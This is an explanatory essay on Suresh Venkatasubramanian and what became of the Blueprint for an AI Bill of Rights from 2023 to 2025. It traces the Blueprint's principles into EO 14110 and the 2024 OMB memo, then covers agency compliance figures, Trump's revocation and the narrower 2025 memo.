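# Suresh Venkatasubramanian on what became of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2023–2025

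## What the Blueprint was and what Venkatasubramanian did on it

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a white paper on how to protect people from harm by automated systems. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published it in October 2022. The paper has no legal force, but over the next two and a half years the Biden administration put some of its ideas into Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110) and binding rules for federal agencies, and the Trump administration then revoked the order and replaced the rules. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, co-wrote the Blueprint and has discussed it in interviews and testimony since the day it came out.

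His background is in algorithms and computational geometry, according to his official Brown University biography, *Suresh Venkatasubramanian*. He taught at the University of Utah before moving to Brown. By 2023 he had spent about a decade on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions turn out worse for some groups than for others and how to measure and correct the difference. He told senators in *Remarks delivered by Suresh Venkatasubramanian* (2023) that IBM distributes a system that includes one of his methods for reducing bias. He also sat on the board of the American Civil Liberties Union in Utah from 2017 to 2021.

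Venkatasubramanian joined OSTP in May 2021 as assistant director for science and justice. His appointment ended on 15 August 2022, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science*. OSTP released the Blueprint on 4 October, so he had already left when he began defending it in public. He told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that a whole team wrote it and that the plan went back to an October 2021 op-ed by Alondra Nelson, then a deputy director of OSTP. The team met companies, advocates and a group of high-school activists, held public sessions by topic, and issued a formal request for information on biometrics. It also had to make agencies across the government comfortable with the text, which he gave as one reason the Blueprint took so long.

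He founded the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination, and Redesign at Brown and still directs it. He told Hendrix that he now wanted to make the AI Bill of Rights a reality.

### The five principles and the test for coverage

OSTP addressed its five principles to "you", the person on the receiving end of an automated decision.

- Safe and effective systems: developers should consult the communities affected, test a system before deployment and monitor it afterwards. One possible result of the testing is that they do not deploy the system, or withdraw it (an idea that returns, with force behind it, in the 2024 rules for agencies).
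- Algorithmic discrimination protections: designers should assess equity during design, look for disparities before and after release, and publish an independent evaluation where possible.
- Data privacy: organisations should collect only the data that the specific context strictly requires, and should rely on consent only where people can meaningfully give it.
- Notice and explanation: people should know that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
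- Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can quickly put a problem right.

In plainer terms, Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that technology should work, should not discriminate, should not be used to gather data "willy-nilly", should be accountable and visible, and should have human backup because technologies fail. He was a little surprised that anyone had to say so.

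Most of the document's 73 pages go to a technical companion called *From Principles to Practice*. For each principle, OSTP explained why the protection matters, what people should expect of automated systems, and which existing practices show that the expectation is realistic, according to *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Center for American Progress, 2023). The companion sets the Blueprint apart from the many lists of AI ethics principles that companies and governments had already published, because it gave officials material they could copy when drafting rules.

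Under OSTP's two-part test, the Blueprint applies to (1) automated systems that (2) have the potential to "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. Rights include civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. Opportunities include education, housing, credit and employment. Critical resources and services include healthcare, financial services and government benefits.

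The test deliberately contains no definition of AI. Venkatasubramanian pointed out that a vendor can call logistic regression (a decades-old statistical method) AI when selling it and something else when a regulator asks. In an interview on the day of the release, Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022), he argued that a spreadsheet whose score keeps someone in detention before trial is as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same. He thought the European Union had made "a big mistake" in trying to define AI in its legislation. He partly conceded that the approach confuses people who expect a list of good and bad technologies. The argument also shifts from the definition of AI to the word "meaningfully", which OSTP explained through examples and left to others to apply.

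### What binds whom

In a legal disclaimer at the front of the Blueprint, OSTP wrote that the paper "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It creates no right that anyone could enforce in court and limits no lawful activity of any agency, including law enforcement and intelligence work. OSTP also acknowledged that the principles might not be appropriate for some government uses.

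A white paper is therefore the weakest of the four kinds of document in this history. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Such orders govern officials and agencies and usually affect private people only indirectly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, issues memoranda that agencies must follow. A statute is an act of Congress.

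| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, such as the Blueprint | Nobody | Any administration can ignore it |
| Executive order, such as EO 14110 | Federal officials and agencies | A later president; in some cases Congress or the courts |
| OMB memo, such as the 2024 rules | The federal agencies it covers | OMB, under the same president or a later one |
| Statute | Whomever Congress names, companies included | Congress, by passing another law; the courts, by striking it down |

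A new president can quickly revoke a predecessor's executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces the history of a rule requiring federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it, Bill Clinton reversed it within weeks of taking office, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order, and Barack Obama revoked that one. An OMB memo can rest on an executive order, a statute or both, and which of these it rests on matters once a president revokes the order.

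### The defence of a non-binding paper

The press reception was mixed. A week after the release, Hendrix raised two reporters' complaints with Venkatasubramanian. A WIRED reporter had objected that the Blueprint was not binding and left out the large technology companies, and one at Protocol had said it was short on specific recommendations for rules.

Venkatasubramanian agreed that the Blueprint was not binding but disputed how much this mattered. OSTP makes neither laws nor regulations, he said, and its staff could not even talk to the Federal Trade Commission without lawyers present. If the team had aimed for something like the EU's AI Act, he said, the paper "might never have happened". He also disagreed that OSTP had written it only for the federal government. Next, he wanted state legislators to put the principles into their bills, regulators to use them in guidance, and advocates to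 press for them. He would welcome a federal law, but said "there's no point waiting for one big thing to happen".

This is a good argument for publishing the paper. It gives less reason to think anyone would follow the paper, since every step he listed depended on someone else choosing to act. His best evidence that they would was that the team had tested draft ideas with agencies while writing, to see whether the advice was useful to them.

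Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution who studied algorithms and policy, took part in the same conversation and mostly supported the Blueprint. He said that people were tired of AI ethics statements but that one from the White House was different, and that the Trump administration had never put civil liberties at the centre of its considerable work on AI. He liked the Blueprint's reliance on sector regulators. Federal housing officials, for instance, were looking at automated property appraisal together with the licensing of human appraisers. In his experience, serious algorithmic harms always involved both software and people.

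He said that calling a large advisory document a "bill of rights" was probably a communications error. Venkatasubramanian replied, drily, that the team may have had one or two discussions about the title. The critic also said that the list of agency actions accompanying the paper had gaps in insurance and access to higher education, and a "somewhat disconcerting" one in law enforcement, and that some agencies lacked the powers they would need. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, could act against an employer that used hiring software but not against the vendor that sold it.

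Engler and Venkatasubramanian also agreed that agencies had responded poorly to two binding executive orders from the first Trump administration, which required them to list their own uses of AI and review their authority to regulate AI in their fields. Engler called the resulting lists very sparse and said that only the Department of Health and Human Services had taken the review seriously. Venkatasubramanian was harsher, saying that the agencies had missed their schedule and that it was fair to call this a failure. He suspected that the questions were partly at fault, because they were loose enough for agencies to answer without revealing much. A binding order can therefore also achieve little if its demands are vague, which is an argument for the kind of detail in the companion.

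### The first year

The clearest trace of the Blueprint in its first months is in an executive order. In *Executive Order 14091*, a racial equity order of 16 February, Biden (2023) told agencies to design, acquire and use AI "in a manner that advances equity", consistent with applicable law. The order's definition of algorithmic discrimination came directly from the Blueprint, according to Data & Society's *A New Executive Order Ties Equity in AI* (2023). Fast Company found the wording "almost verbatim", in a passage that CCC Blog's *Former Council Member Suresh Venkatasubramanian Featured in Article* (2023) reproduces. Within five months, a definition from the nonbinding Blueprint had become part of an order that bound federal agencies. Data & Society's writer welcomed this but doubted that agencies had the staff, money or methods to act on it, and thought that orders would not be enough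 without Congress.

The White House presented that year as one of steady progress. Mulligan (2023), in *Remarks of Principal Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer Deirdre K. Mulligan*, cited the equity order, which was binding, and two measures that were not: a public exercise at the DEF CON security conference in which participants tested companies' models against risks from the Blueprint, and voluntary commitments by 15 AI companies.

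For *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) searched the publicly accessible records of 15 federal departments, starting in October 2023, for mentions of the Blueprint and for work in line with its principles. Five departments (Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs) had named it in a public document. Twelve departments, including those five, had done work after October 2022 that matched at least one principle. The researchers could not connect that work to the Blueprint, and they concluded that its impact across the departments was "limited to non-existent".

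Much of their case rests on what departments did before the Blueprint. Health and Human Services had an AI strategy in January 2021 and a "trustworthy AI" playbook that September. The Defense Department began work on AI principles in 2018. When departments gave a reason for later steps, they sometimes cited an older executive order. Treasury, for example, appointed a responsible-AI official in December 2022 under a plan for complying with a Trump order of 2020. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave every department another reason to act, unrelated to anything OSTP had published.

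The study is good evidence that departments seldom cited the Blueprint but much weaker evidence about its influence, as Lage and colleagues acknowledge. Officials who follow an advisory paper don't have to say so in public records, and the researchers interviewed nobody. They did not systematically cover independent agencies or the departments' own sub-units, and they left out companies and the states, where Venkatasubramanian had placed many of his hopes. Some details are also inconsistent. If 12 of the 15 departments had matching work, three did not, but a footnote names only two, Interior and Transportation, and the conclusion describes Transportation as the only one behind. Comparing dates is also less reliable for work from 2021 or 2022, because OSTP was then trying out its ideas on agencies. A playbook that predates the Blueprint may still have drawn on the drafting, or the drafting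 on the playbook. The Defense Department's principles are years older, so the Blueprint cannot be credited with them.

In his *Testimony of Suresh Venkatasubramanian* to the EEOC on 31 January 2023, Venkatasubramanian urged the commission to issue enforcement guidance for hiring software. He wanted the guidance to direct developers to validate their systems, including the human operators, to measure and reduce disparities between groups, to keep monitoring for drift, and to use only data with a demonstrated causal connection to the job. These proposals were much like the Blueprint applied to one sector. But he wanted the commission to require the testing and only to "strongly encourage" explainable models and human oversight, which correspond to the Blueprint's last two principles. The EEOC also had no enforcement power over the vendors who build such systems, a limit he and Engler had discussed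 the previous autumn.

Others pressed the president directly. Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023) reported on 5 September that more than 60 organisations wanted him to require agencies to adhere to the Blueprint. In a joint letter, the Center for American Progress (2023) and the other groups asked him to do this through the AI executive order he was then preparing. Democratic lawmakers also recommended the Blueprint as a foundation for the order, in a letter of 11 October posted on the U.S. Senate (2023) website.

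On 24 October Venkatasubramanian spoke at a Senate forum on AI and innovation. He asked Congress for legislation requiring AI systems to be tested, fair, careful with data and explainable, and requiring companies to demonstrate this to an independent authority instead of assessing themselves. He had been among those who recommended trying a voluntary approach, but his reasoning had shifted since the previous October. Executives and engineers had repeatedly told him that a company gains nothing by adopting such practices if its competitors do not, and that uncertainty about future rules was a reason to wait. Biden signed EO 14110 six days after the forum.

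## How the Blueprint entered the 2023 executive order and the 2024 rules for agencies

EO 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, ran to about 20,000 words and addressed two largely separate worries. One was that the most powerful AI models could help people do great damage. Developers of these models, which the order called "dual-use foundation models", had to notify the government when training them and share results with it, according to BigDATAwire's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI and Data Privacy Gets Mostly Favorable Reactions* (2023). The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines such a model as having at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and performing well, or being easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make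 biological weapons and evading human control. This definition depends on a model's size and dangerous capabilities, whereas OSTP had considered only how a system could affect people's rights, opportunities and access to services.

The other worry was the Blueprint's own. In a section on equity and civil rights, Biden named the Blueprint among the "important steps" on which his administration would build, next to the February equity order and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That passage was a statement of policy, and it told nobody to do anything in particular. The instruction came in section 10.1, where Biden directed OMB to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, quote the clause. OMB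 was to include, "where appropriate", these practices derived from the Blueprint and the NIST framework:

- consulting the public;
- assessing the quality of data;
- assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination;
- giving notice that AI is in use;
- continuously monitoring and evaluating AI after deployment;
- granting human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions.

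The groups that had asked Biden in August and September to make agencies follow the Blueprint therefore got much of what they wanted, though section 10.1 applied only to the government's own AI. The list also left out two of the Blueprint's more demanding ideas, testing before deployment and a way to opt out, but OMB later put both into its rules.

### Venkatasubramanian's reaction

Venkatasubramanian's signed response to the order hardly touches any of this. He wrote about the section on innovation and competition, which he found "surprisingly bold", for New America's collection *Public Interest Technologists React to Executive Order on AI* (16 November 2023). He approved of the measures to attract foreign talent, fund shared research computing and encourage the Federal Trade Commission to act against concentration in the industry, but called them incomplete. He thought the order emphasized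 foreign talent and neglected people at home, especially in communities with little presence in technology. He also thought its focus on science and engineering overlooked how much AI work depends on the social sciences. He wanted scientists to validate whatever they learned from large language models, which is close to the Blueprint's first principle.

Among the other contributors, Charlton McIlwain of New York University liked the clarity of the rights provisions and the mandates to investigate and prosecute discrimination, but complained that the order used the word "equity" without defining it. OMB's rules later adopted the definition from the February equity order. Beth Simone Noveck of Northeastern University asked whether the government was so focused on risk that it would fail to use AI for good.

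On 7 November Venkatasubramanian had also discussed the order with Sorelle Friedler, another co-author of the Blueprint, at an online event hosted by Data & Society, a research institute on whose board he sat. In its write-up, *Decoding the AI Executive Order* (2023), the institute welcomed the commitment to mandatory practices "drawing heavily from the Blueprint" and worried about getting money and people in place quickly enough. The write-up attributes none of these opinions to him. Neither publication records what he thought of section 10.1.

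### How the 2024 memo worked

OMB published its draft rules on 1 November 2023, two days after the order, so its staff must have started work well before Biden signed it. OMB received 208 written comments by the 5 December deadline, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). On 28 March 2024, it issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), referred to here as the 2024 memo.

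OMB based the memo on the order and on two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. Because the statutes apply to independent regulatory agencies, OMB's rules covered those agencies even though the order did not.

Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and review every current or planned use of AI, starting by classifying it. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if the effect was on human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB also listed purposes it presumed to fall into one category or the other, such as assessing risk in law enforcement and detecting cheating by students. A chief AI officer could overturn the presumption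 for a particular system only with a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days.

The second step was to apply the minimum practices. Before using a covered system, an agency had to write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, the risks and the quality of the data. It also had to test the system in conditions close to real use and have someone who had not helped develop the system review the results. During use, the agency had to monitor the system, have people review it at least once a year, train its operators, and publish a plain-language description.

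OMB added further duties for rights-impacting AI. Agencies had to:

- check whether the system used protected characteristics such as race, or stand-ins for them, and whether its performance differed significantly between demographic groups;
- mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and keep watching for new ones;
- consult affected communities and use what they said;
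- notify people when the AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits;
- offer human review and a possible remedy to anyone who contested the result;
- let people opt out in favour of a human, where practicable.

OMB required any agency that had not done all this by 1 December 2024 to stop using the system until it complied. OSTP had listed withdrawing a system only as a possible outcome of testing.

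Agencies could delay or avoid compliance in two ways. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year for a use of AI that could not feasibly comply in time. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a requirement after finding that it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to OMB, and the agency had to publish a summary where the law allowed. But OMB had also made the same officer responsible for promoting AI inside the agency, which gave the officer some reason to find a safeguard too burdensome.

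### The exceptions for security and policing

OMB exempted intelligence agencies from the minimum practices but encouraged them to follow the practices anyway. Its rules also excluded AI that forms part of a national security system. The Defense Department had to report totals for its AI uses but did not have to list each one. OMB explained that other policies, including a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, already governed these systems, and that Biden had ordered a separate memorandum on AI in national security.

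Law enforcement agencies got partial exceptions. They still had to assess and test covered systems, but they could delay notice to someone under investigation, withhold sensitive information from the public description, and refuse an opt-out when the AI was used only to investigate crime or fraud. Some of this is hard to avoid, since a suspect can't sensibly opt out of an investigation. The blanket exemption for intelligence work is harder to defend on those grounds, because an agency can test software for errors without telling its targets anything. People wrongly flagged by such software may never learn of it, so internal testing matters more for them than for most people.

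The gap goes back to the Blueprint, whose disclaimer had already excluded lawful activity by police and intelligence agencies. OMB also did not require agencies to ask federal grant recipients to follow the practices, so a state could use federal money to run a benefits system for its residents and have no obligations to them under the memo.

### What OMB kept, narrowed and left out

Friedler and the law professor Andrew Selbst wrote the most detailed comparison of the two texts. Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint at OSTP and contributed to the 2024 memo, so she knows first-hand how they were drafted, but she also has an interest in showing that the Blueprint mattered. Most of their evidence is wording that anyone can check.

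The Blueprint and OMB's rules match most closely in the categories they cover. OSTP grouped effects under civil rights, equal opportunities and access to critical services, and OMB's definition of rights-impacting AI uses the same three groups with similar examples, adding insurance to the list of opportunities. The passages on testing share whole phrases. Both documents call for tests to make sure that a system will work in its real-world context, and both say that testing "should follow domain-specific best practices, when available". OMB also adopted the Blueprint's "fallback and escalation system" for people who want to appeal or contest a result, but it required agencies to provide human review only "where practicable" and a remedy only "if appropriate".

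OMB narrowed the test for coverage more seriously. The Blueprint applies to any system with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people, while the memo applied only where the output was a principal basis for the decision. The difference matters most for software that sorts cases before a person decides them. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) describes a Social Security model that picks out disability claims likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them quickly. Because a person still makes each decision, an agency could argue that the model is not its principal basis, even though the model affects who waits.

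OMB also defined AI, which OSTP had deliberately avoided doing. The definition was broad, and no system was too simple to qualify. The Department of Veterans Affairs sorts patients by health risk using the Care Assessment Needs score, a set of logistic regression models. Friedler and Selbst cite it as the kind of simple but consequential system that the definition covers. But OMB excluded software that only follows rules written by people. In 2022, Venkatasubramanian gave the example of a spreadsheet whose score keeps someone in detention before trial. The memo would not cover that spreadsheet if officials had written the scoring rules by hand.

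The OMB memo largely dropped the Blueprint's data privacy protections. OMB said the memo did not replace more general federal policies that also apply to AI, including those on privacy. Agencies had to document where their data came from and whether it suited the purpose, but the minimum practices did not include the Blueprint's call for organisations to collect only the data they strictly need. Friedler and Selbst offer two explanations. Some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 was already sufficient, which made new rules hard to justify internally, and a different office within OMB was in charge of privacy. They describe the first explanation as anecdotal, though Friedler was in a position to hear it.

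Biden had also told OMB to draw on the NIST framework, and the memo could have resembled it much more closely. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Each organisation identifies the risks it cares about and decides how much of them to accept, so one with a high tolerance can follow the framework while doing little or nothing. OMB instead named the harms agencies had to manage and the steps they had to take. Friedler and Selbst attribute this choice at least partly to the Blueprint's civil-rights approach. That is plausible given how much wording the memo shares with the Blueprint, but the AI in Government Act had separately required OMB to address bias, and rules meant to bind every agency would have needed some common minimum anyway.

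Still, the borrowing meant that departments that had never cited the Blueprint now had to follow parts of it, which changes the account Lage and colleagues gave of its first year.

### Compliance

Agencies had to publish inventories of their AI uses, which give the first evidence of whether they followed the rules. In mid-December 2024, 37 agencies reported 1,757 uses, of which 227 were rights- or safety-impacting, according to Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). The Justice Department reported late. By 23 January 2025 the total of covered uses had risen to 351, an increase equal to Justice's 124. These are the counts for selected departments in OMB's consolidated *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025):

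| Department | Uses reported | Rights- or safety-impacting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 | 63% |
| Justice | 240 | 124 | 52% |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 | 19% |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 | 1% |
| All agencies | 2,133 | 351 | 16% |

Veterans Affairs and Justice together account for more than three quarters of the covered uses, but they didn't necessarily run the most dangerous AI. Each agency classified its own uses, and one that counted more of them as covered took on more work and looked worse in the totals. Homeland Security first put 33% of its uses in the covered categories, then cut this to 20%, downgrading several immigration tools, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

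Most of the covered systems did not meet the deadline in full. OMB granted extensions for 206 of the 227 uses reported in December, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. At most 21 uses had none, so Veterans Affairs must have had extensions for at least 124 of its 145. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* describes the extensions as granted "in select cases", though they covered about nine in ten of the reported uses. They could run until December 2025, more than ten months into the next presidency.

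An agency needed an extension even if it had missed only one practice. The same officials reported that by 16 December agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. They had made less progress on the protections that a member of the public would notice, the part of the Blueprint addressed most directly to "you". Only about half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing, contesting the result or opting out. Agencies were doing the internal paperwork first, perhaps because it was easier.

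Some agencies also knew little about the systems they were running. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* reported that outside vendors had built more than half of the 227 systems entirely, and that agencies reported having no documentation for at least 25. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported complete documentation for just 17% of entries in the full 2024 inventory, covered or not.

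The agencies' plans had given some warning of this. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, reviewed 31 of them and found five main themes. The only encouraging one was that agencies had widely adopted the NIST framework, which lets each organisation choose its own tolerance for risk. The Department of Justice wrote in its plan that it was still setting up a process for impact assessments.

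Justice's inventory was correspondingly thin. Das and colleagues found that the department left blank every required answer about whether its systems used personally identifiable information. It also classed LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial product, as rights-impacting but did not answer the question about an impact assessment, so the public cannot tell whether anyone did one. Veterans Affairs disclosed more that year, despite its extensions. Its entry for the Care Assessment Needs score listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the model's inputs, which outsiders would need to know to start asking about discrimination.

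There is less evidence on whether the threat of shutdown worked. Homeland Security ended a handful of AI programs by the close of 2024, including one that analysed the text of asylum applications, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory*. The timing fits the December deadline, but agencies also drop software because it is expensive or does not work. Just Futures Law, the advocacy group that did the analysis, concluded that publishing the inventory was the only one of Biden's AI requirements that Homeland Security had met.

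## The revocation of January 2025 and what remained of the rules

Donald Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. His order, EO 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025), cancelled dozens of Biden's orders at once, including ones on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and sanctions in the West Bank. It also revoked the February 2023 equity order, which had taken its definition of algorithmic discrimination from the Blueprint.

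Trump gave no reason specific to AI in the revocation order. He wrote of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in every agency, and his examples were diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy. He gave his reasons on AI three days later in EO 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), where he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and described existing policies as barriers to innovation. The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. That December, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he described EO 14110 as "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

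That charge has more to do with the order's provisions on powerful models than with the section derived from the Blueprint, which bound only federal agencies. The administration complained that the agency rules slowed the government down. In a White House (2025) announcement of the replacement rules, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed slow federal adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

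### What stopped and what stayed

The revocation immediately ended the requirement that companies building the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. Biden had imposed it through the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, and it was in effect until that Monday, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Work on proposed regulations also stopped, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

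Agencies had already finished most of the order's other tasks. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded", Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Associated Press. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* also found that the repeal had little substantive effect and that any real change would show in OMB's memos. The AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test advanced models with companies, stayed open for the time being.

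The 2024 memo also stayed in effect, because revoking the order did not withdraw it. In EO 14148 Trump told two White House councils to review what agencies had done under the cancelled orders, and in EO 14179 he gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo "as necessary". OMB missed the 24 March deadline by ten days, so the Biden rules remained formally in force for more than ten weeks of the new presidency. They may not have constrained agencies much, because Trump told agencies to use "all available exemptions" where they could not immediately remove an obstacle to the new policy, and the memo already let chief AI officers waive its requirements.

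### The reactions of January

Venkatasubramanian gave his view to the IAPP. Its article is undated but must date from 21 to 23 January, because it mentions Stargate, a data-centre venture that Trump promoted on the 21st, and describes a Trump order on AI as only a possibility.

He said it was unclear whether any of Biden's safety measures would return in a different form. He expected the reversal to embolden companies to pause adopting safety measures, and possibly to resist working with safety institutes around the world. That could increase attempts to weaken the guidance the EU was then writing on implementing its AI Act. He said the technology industry had been "clamoring for a lighter touch on regulation" while arguing that companies could adopt many governance principles voluntarily. He said "we are now in the middle of a live experiment" to see whether that was true.

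Venkatasubramanian had reason to expect the experiment to fail. Fifteen months earlier, he had told senators that companies see no gain in adopting good practices their competitors ignore. But EO 14110 had never required companies to follow the Blueprint in their dealings with the public. The revocation removed a reporting duty and some political pressure, so conditions before and after it differ less than the word "experiment" suggests.

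In the same article Cameron Kerry, a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, expected more continuity. He thought Biden's order broadly resembled Trump's first-term orders, which included agency plans for trustworthy, safe AI that protects privacy and individual rights. He also doubted the administration would want advanced models to reach China. Kerry turned out to be right about the rules for agencies, and the April memo settled the question Venkatasubramanian had left open, at least for the government's own AI. The memo has no bearing on Venkatasubramanian's fears about companies and Europe.

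Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint, told the Associated Press that Trump was less supportive of privacy, civil liberties and civil rights, and warned that Americans already mistrust AI more than people in most developed countries do. Alexandr Wang, the head of the AI company Scale, who was optimistic about the new administration, called Biden's order too long but would not name anything harmful in it. In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, Frazier (2025) predicted that any new order would omit safeguards on privacy, misinformation and bias. EO 14179 omitted them, though OMB later included privacy and civil rights in its memo.

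It is hard to find any public comment by Venkatasubramanian on that memo, which dealt with the Blueprint's ideas far more directly than the revocation did.

### What OMB kept and what it cut

On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced the 2024 rules with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (the 2025 memo). The memo merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI, with one set of minimum practices.

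Most of the requirements survived. Agencies must still test a system and complete an independently reviewed impact assessment before using it, then monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer an appeal "when appropriate" and seek feedback from the public. An agency whose system does not comply "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The definition of AI is unchanged, and the output must still be a principal basis for a decision, so it remains unclear whether the rules cover software that only sorts cases for a human.

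Friedler and Selbst count about 14,700 words in the old memo and 9,700 in the new one, and they concede that some of the cuts may be tidying. But OMB clearly made substantive cuts when it removed the duty to notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them and the option to have a human handle the case instead. The only remaining opt-out is in a new exemption that lets pilot programmes skip the minimum practices if they are small and short and if people can, "when possible", choose whether to take part. People may therefore be able to opt out during a pilot, but they lose that option if the agency adopts the system permanently.

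OMB also deleted the words "equity" and "bias", along with the explicit duties to compare performance across demographic groups and to mitigate harmful disparities that were not illegal. Agencies now have to look for effects that may violate privacy, civil rights or civil liberties law, and apply "appropriate mitigations". Their impact assessments must still describe any data about legally protected groups.

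Other changes make the rules easier to escape or satisfy:

- **Classification.** OMB still lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, but it dropped election systems and a range of education uses. To rebut the presumption, an agency official now only has to notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the memo no longer demands a risk assessment.
- **Acceptance of risk.** In 2024 OMB told agencies not to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. The 2025 memo instead asks a named official to sign for the risk, and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the system's mission. That person has an obvious interest in seeing it deployed.
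- **Timing.** Agencies got a new year-long deadline, to 3 April 2026. Even the systems with the longest extensions under the old memo would have had to comply four months sooner.

### Disparate impact

Limiting the concern to illegal discrimination matters more because Trump soon took a narrow view of what is illegal. On 23 April 2025 he signed EO 14281 against disparate-impact liability, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, even if no one intended to discriminate. His goal was to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order* quotes it.

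The administration objects that the doctrine pushes institutions into race-conscious policies to "rebalance outcomes along racial lines" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025). Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that include it. One of those agencies was the EEOC, which Venkatasubramanian had urged two years earlier to act on biased hiring software.

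Discrimination by software is rarely intentional. It usually happens because a model relies on something that correlates with race or sex, so disparate impact is the legal doctrine most likely to apply. Suppose an agency finds that its model wrongly rejects one group twice as often as another. The 2024 memo required the agency to address any harmful disparity, lawful or not. Under the 2025 memo, the agency's lawyers could follow the president's view that an unintended disparity is not illegal and conclude that it needs no mitigation.

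Friedler and Selbst say that this view plainly misstates current law, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But the agencies apply the memo to themselves. Friedler and Selbst do not name any agency that has used the argument, so for now its use is a risk created by how the two documents fit together.

### An invented example

Take an invented case. A woman applies to a federal agency for a disability benefit. A statistical model scores her claim as weak, and an official who relies mainly on the score refuses it. Here is what each document would offer her, assuming full compliance and no waiver:

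| | Blueprint | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agency tell her about the AI? | It should | It must | No such duty |
| Does she learn how the score affected the result? | She should | Only if other law requires it | Only if other law requires it |
| Can a person reconsider the decision? | Yes, promptly | Yes, where practicable | Yes, "when appropriate" |
| Could she have chosen a human from the start? | Yes, where appropriate | Yes, where practicable | No, except perhaps in a pilot |
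| Does the agency compare error rates between groups? | It should | It must | Not explicitly required |
| What if the agency ignores all this? | Nothing | It must stop using the model | It must stop using the model |

She can still appeal the refusal, but now that notice is no longer required, she may never learn that there was a score to contest. The agency's public inventory might list the model, but she would have to think to look there. OMB also states in the 2025 memo that the memo creates no rights for the public, so she could not rely on it in court.

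In practice the gap between the last two columns was smaller, because many systems still lacked the appeals and opt-outs that the 2024 memo required.

### Why so much survived

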